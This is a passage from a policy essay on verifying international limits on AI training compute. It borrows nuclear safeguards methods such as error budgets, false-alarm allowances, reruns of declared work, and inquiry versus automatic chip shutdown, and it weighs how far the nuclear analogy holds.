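Large operators have the same problem as large reprocessing plants, because the error grows with throughput. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If an owner spreads a training run of 10²⁶ operations over ten sites like this one, each site's share is 10²⁵. Adding the ten balances helps only if their errors are independent. The chance of detection is then about 80%. If all ten sites use the same wrong figure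 to convert power into operations, the errors add up and the chance falls back to 20%.

### An error budget

To justify a σ of 1%, evaluators would have to list every source of error and its size. An invented budget for the site might look like this:

| Source of error | Effect on the annual total |
|---|---|
| Noise in each chip's power meter (2%, independent) | 0.006% |
| Calibration shared by all the meters | 0.5% |
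| Conversion from energy to operations | 0.8% |
| Operations credited to declared work | 0.3% |
| Whole balance | 0.99% |

The random errors of 100,000 meters almost cancel out, so buying more precise meters would waste money unless they were also better calibrated. Halving the conversion error would reduce σ to 0.7% and raise the chance of detecting 10²⁵ operations from 20% to 30%.

The conversion is also the least understood step. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. A fixed conversion factor could therefore be wrong by much more than 0.8%.

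Inspectors could avoid this conversion by counting the hours that chips are active and assuming that the declared work ran efficiently. But an owner whose chips ran inefficiently could then appear to be hiding work. If inspectors assume that the site could reach 50% of capacity and it actually reaches 40%, the declared work explains only 80% of the chip-hours. The remaining 20% would be enough for a hidden run of 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations. To avoid such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate of the best achievable efficiency and giving owners technical help to reach it.

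Recalculation can also set off a false alarm. During training, chips often repeat part of a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result from memory. The power meter registers the repeated operations, but an estimate based on the model and its data may omit them. If the chips recalculate the model's output once at every step, they do about a third more work. An honestly declared run of 10²⁶ operations would then leave 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained and trigger an alarm 84% of the time. An agreement could cap recalculation, but Baker and colleagues warn that a complete ban would make training substantially less efficient.

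Interrupted jobs are the nearest equivalent of hold-up. When a chip fails during a training run, the staff may have to return to the last saved weights and repeat the work done since then. If a site loses 3% of its computation this way and doesn't declare it, the chance of an alarm is 91%. As with plutonium in gloveboxes, measuring and declaring the loss would be better than raising the threshold.

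The parties should publish the budget, or at least share it with each other. A cheat can use σ to work out how much it can hide, but without σ nobody can judge whether a discrepancy is large or whether an owner has exaggerated its errors to get a higher threshold.

### From 876 million tests to a few

Automated monitoring makes it easy to test far too often. If a program checks every chip at the site once an hour, it performs 876 million tests a year. With an α of 1% per test, it would raise almost 9 million false alarms a year, or about 24,000 a day. No inspectorate could investigate that many, and staff would probably learn to ignore them, as staff did at THORP.

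Raising the threshold seems a simple way to keep the yearly false-alarm probability at 5%. If the 876 million tests were independent, each would need an α of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. For a normal distribution, that puts the threshold at 6.4 standard deviations, only about four times the threshold for a single test at 5%.

Nobody knows whether the errors follow a normal distribution that far from the mean. If they have the same standard deviation but follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the same threshold produces about 180,000 false alarms a year instead of one every 20 years. The two distributions are hard to tell apart in a modest sample. If a software error also corrupts one reading in a million badly enough to exceed the threshold, it causes 876 false alarms a year, whatever the distribution of the measurement noise.

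A threshold this high can also miss a real hidden run. Suppose the owner spreads a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations evenly over the whole site for a year, so that it makes up 7.9% of each chip's work. If an hourly reading from one chip has a random error of 20%, the run shifts that reading by only 0.4 standard deviations. Even with 876 million tests, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold of 6.4 standard deviations is slightly below one half. If the inspectors add the readings together, the random error almost disappears, and the run is nearly eight times the remaining systematic error.

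Inspectors should therefore pool the readings before they test them, much as Kimpson and colleagues combine a day's recordings into one decision. The nuclear practice of setting one yearly allowance for all tests can then work. One possible division of 5% is:

| Test | Share of the yearly allowance | α for each test |
|---|---|---|
| One annual compute balance | 2% | 2% |
| 52 weekly balances | 1% | 0.019% |
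| 12 monthly counts of the chips | 1% | 0.083% |
| 1,000 reruns of declared work | 1% | 0.001% |

The annual balance is for detecting slow runs. It would still be practically certain to detect a run of 10²⁶ operations, but would detect one of 10²⁵ only about 10% of the time. The weekly balances are for detecting fast runs, and their alarm threshold is 3.55 standard deviations. If each has an error of 1% of the week's work, a run of 10²⁵ operations that takes eight weeks has a 95% chance of setting off an alarm in its first week. After an alarm, readings from single chips can still guide inspectors to the racks that did the unexplained work. If the readings are used only for this, they need no share of the false-alarm allowance.

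### Declarations that balance

An owner can keep the compute balance at zero by lying about what the chips did, much as a nuclear operator could keep complete records for a store of empty cans. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who declares 80% of a data centre's compute as inference and 20% as training, when the whole facility is training one model. At the example site, that would hide 10²⁷ training operations without creating a discrepancy in the total.

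Inspectors would have to rerun a random sample of the declared work. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations is 0.8% of the site's computation. If inspectors sample equal portions of the declared work and every false portion fails the check, they need 290 reruns for a 90% chance of finding one. With a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per rerun, an honest owner would face at least one false alarm in 25% of such inspections. With the table's probability of 0.001%, that would fall to 0.3%.

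Some false declarations would pass a simple rerun. According to Baker and colleagues, an owner could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit code containing useless calculations it never ran, or choose inference work whose results it can predict with little computation. Each trick inflates the declared work, just as a nuclear plant operator might invent a drum of waste to account for missing plutonium. Inspectors could look for duplicates, examine the code and compare intermediate results. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest to rule out.

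### What follows an alarm

The agreement should specify the follow-up before the first alarm, while nobody knows whom it will affect. Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly severe steps. Inspectors first ask for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts. They can then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips and workloads, and after that use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they can demand that the owner switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. A party that repeatedly produces ambiguous results could also face partial penalties.

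The cases at Tokai and THORP suggest setting a deadline and naming a responsible person for each step in investigating an alarm. At a data centre, the first week might be spent correcting job logs and looking for interrupted runs, and the second recalibrating a sample of meters and rerunning declared work on chips that both sides trust. The agreement should also state what evidence closes an alarm, because otherwise an owner who can't explain a discrepancy has an incentive to keep negotiating.

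Investigating an alarm is more sensitive for AI compute than at most nuclear plants, because examining a training run may expose the model, data and code that give a company its advantage. Reweighing a can of plutonium oxide reveals little about how a plant works. Baker and colleagues would ideally limit a compliance test's output to yes or no, and warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. Harack and colleagues suggest human review of cases flagged by an automated check, but point out that nobody can wipe a reviewer's memory afterwards.

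A false alarm can therefore expose an honest company's secrets as well as waste its time, which is a reason to set α lower than the measurements alone would suggest. The possibility of learning those secrets also gives a rival state a motive to raise alarms on purpose. A fixed threshold would provide some protection, because inspectors could demand a closer look only if a result exceeded it.

### When the penalty is automatic

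Some proposals omit the inquiry. Ansari describes a design in which a tamper-proof counter halts a chip after a set number of operations. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that block forbidden work or slow down unless they receive regular confirmation that their owner is complying.

If an alarm triggers a penalty directly, α becomes the chance of penalising an honest site. The IAEA could accept a 5% chance of a false alarm because its staff would look for innocent causes before anyone accused a state. Suppose 100 honest sites each have a yearly α of 5%. If follow-up clears 99% of the false alarms, about one penalty falls on the whole group every 20 years. If every alarm triggers the penalty, the group suffers five a year on average. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another estimate, stopping the example site costs $4.8 million a day, not counting the damage to interrupted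 work.

The parties would have to reduce α to 0.05% to make automatic penalties as rare as penalties after an inquiry. This would raise the threshold for the annual balance from 1.645 to 3.29 standard deviations. The alarm would still catch a run of 10²⁶ operations, but the chance of detecting 10²⁵ would fall from 20% to under 1%. The lower α would reduce only false alarms caused by measurement error. A faulty software update could still stop thousands of chips at once, and a saboteur could shut down a competitor by imitating a violation.

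A chip that stops by itself has two advantages. It makes credible the commitment that deterrence depends on in the inspection game, and it acts before the run is complete.

The best compromise is probably to use two thresholds. A discrepancy above the lower one would start an inquiry, and only a much larger one would cause an automatic pause, which the owner could end by providing specified evidence. Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a licensing scheme in which inspectors can see which chips receive permission to run but cannot refuse it. Harack and colleagues suggest that a late request for a new licence could trigger a physical inspection. They caution that AI chips often need maintenance or fail completely, so losing contact with one is not reliable evidence of tampering.

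### Countable chips and vanished calculations

The nuclear comparison works best for the chips themselves, which inspectors can count like fuel assemblies. The agreement could require owners to keep broken chips until an inspector has seen them. Otherwise, an owner could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. At the speeds assumed above, 800 diverted chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year.

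Unlike plutonium, a calculation cannot be measured again after an alarm. Staff at a fuel plant can reweigh the containers and search the pipes, but a calculation leaves only heat, its results and whatever records the owner kept, so the records have to exist before the alarm. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware produce a receipt for each piece of work. An owner could combine the receipts to show that its chips did not, for example, train a model above a certain size. The companion paper on technical options proposes allowing small amounts of unexplained data into the system but logging them, so that they cannot build up unnoticed. The cumulative sum of MUF serves the same purpose for plutonium.

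Keeping the records should be affordable. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing inference data for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Their storage and computing prices imply about 0.2% for storing it for a full year, long enough to cover an annual balance. Objections are more likely to be about privacy, and to come from the people whose prompts are in the records.

The largest gap is in the data used to set thresholds. Monitors of AI compute have no equivalent of the IAEA's target values or its decades of paired measurements. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues report one, but for a simulated data centre. Early thresholds would therefore need the wide margins of a tolerance interval, and monitors would miss more violations as a result.

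Waiting will not close this gap, because each new generation of chips needs its own measurements. Voluntary pilot projects could start collecting them by recording the owner's figures alongside readings from an independent meter. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into sufficiently wide use. Current Nvidia chips already contain performance counters, but they were designed to find faults, not to resist tampering.

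### How far the nuclear record supports the comparison

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed case for learning from nuclear verification. Baker argues that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of monitoring large-scale AI training would be no worse than those states have already managed. States have accepted inspectors near sensitive equipment, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no more than that of nuclear non-proliferation inspections. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states can expand later.

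Baker also found no known major failure in the strongest system of each of three kinds: non-proliferation, limits on US and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. This record is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts at serious violations and cannot include any that went undiscovered. It also reflects the combined work of satellites, intelligence agencies and inspectors. It is therefore weak evidence that a statistical alarm on a compute balance would work.

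The same caution applies to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls the IAEA a vital role model and includes material accountancy among its strengths. Its examples of success are the discovery of undeclared facilities in Iran and of discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. These examples support broad inspection powers more than they support copying the test on material unaccounted for (MUF).

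Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, using the chips' security features, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They think the technical layers will probably be possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. Harack and colleagues similarly think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

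In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools without arguing for or against an "IAEA for AI". Krawec rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, but gives a low rating to a hardware list modelled on the physical inventory because no central body exists to demand one. A compute balance would face the same obstacle, since it requires such a list and much more.

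*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the most direct objection. It argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. Chips and power use are physical too, so the objection does not rule out a compute balance, but it does limit what the balance can establish. Eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous because of the material itself, whereas 10²⁶ operations might produce a model that designs weapons or one that forecasts the weather, and an alarm based on the number of operations cannot distinguish them.
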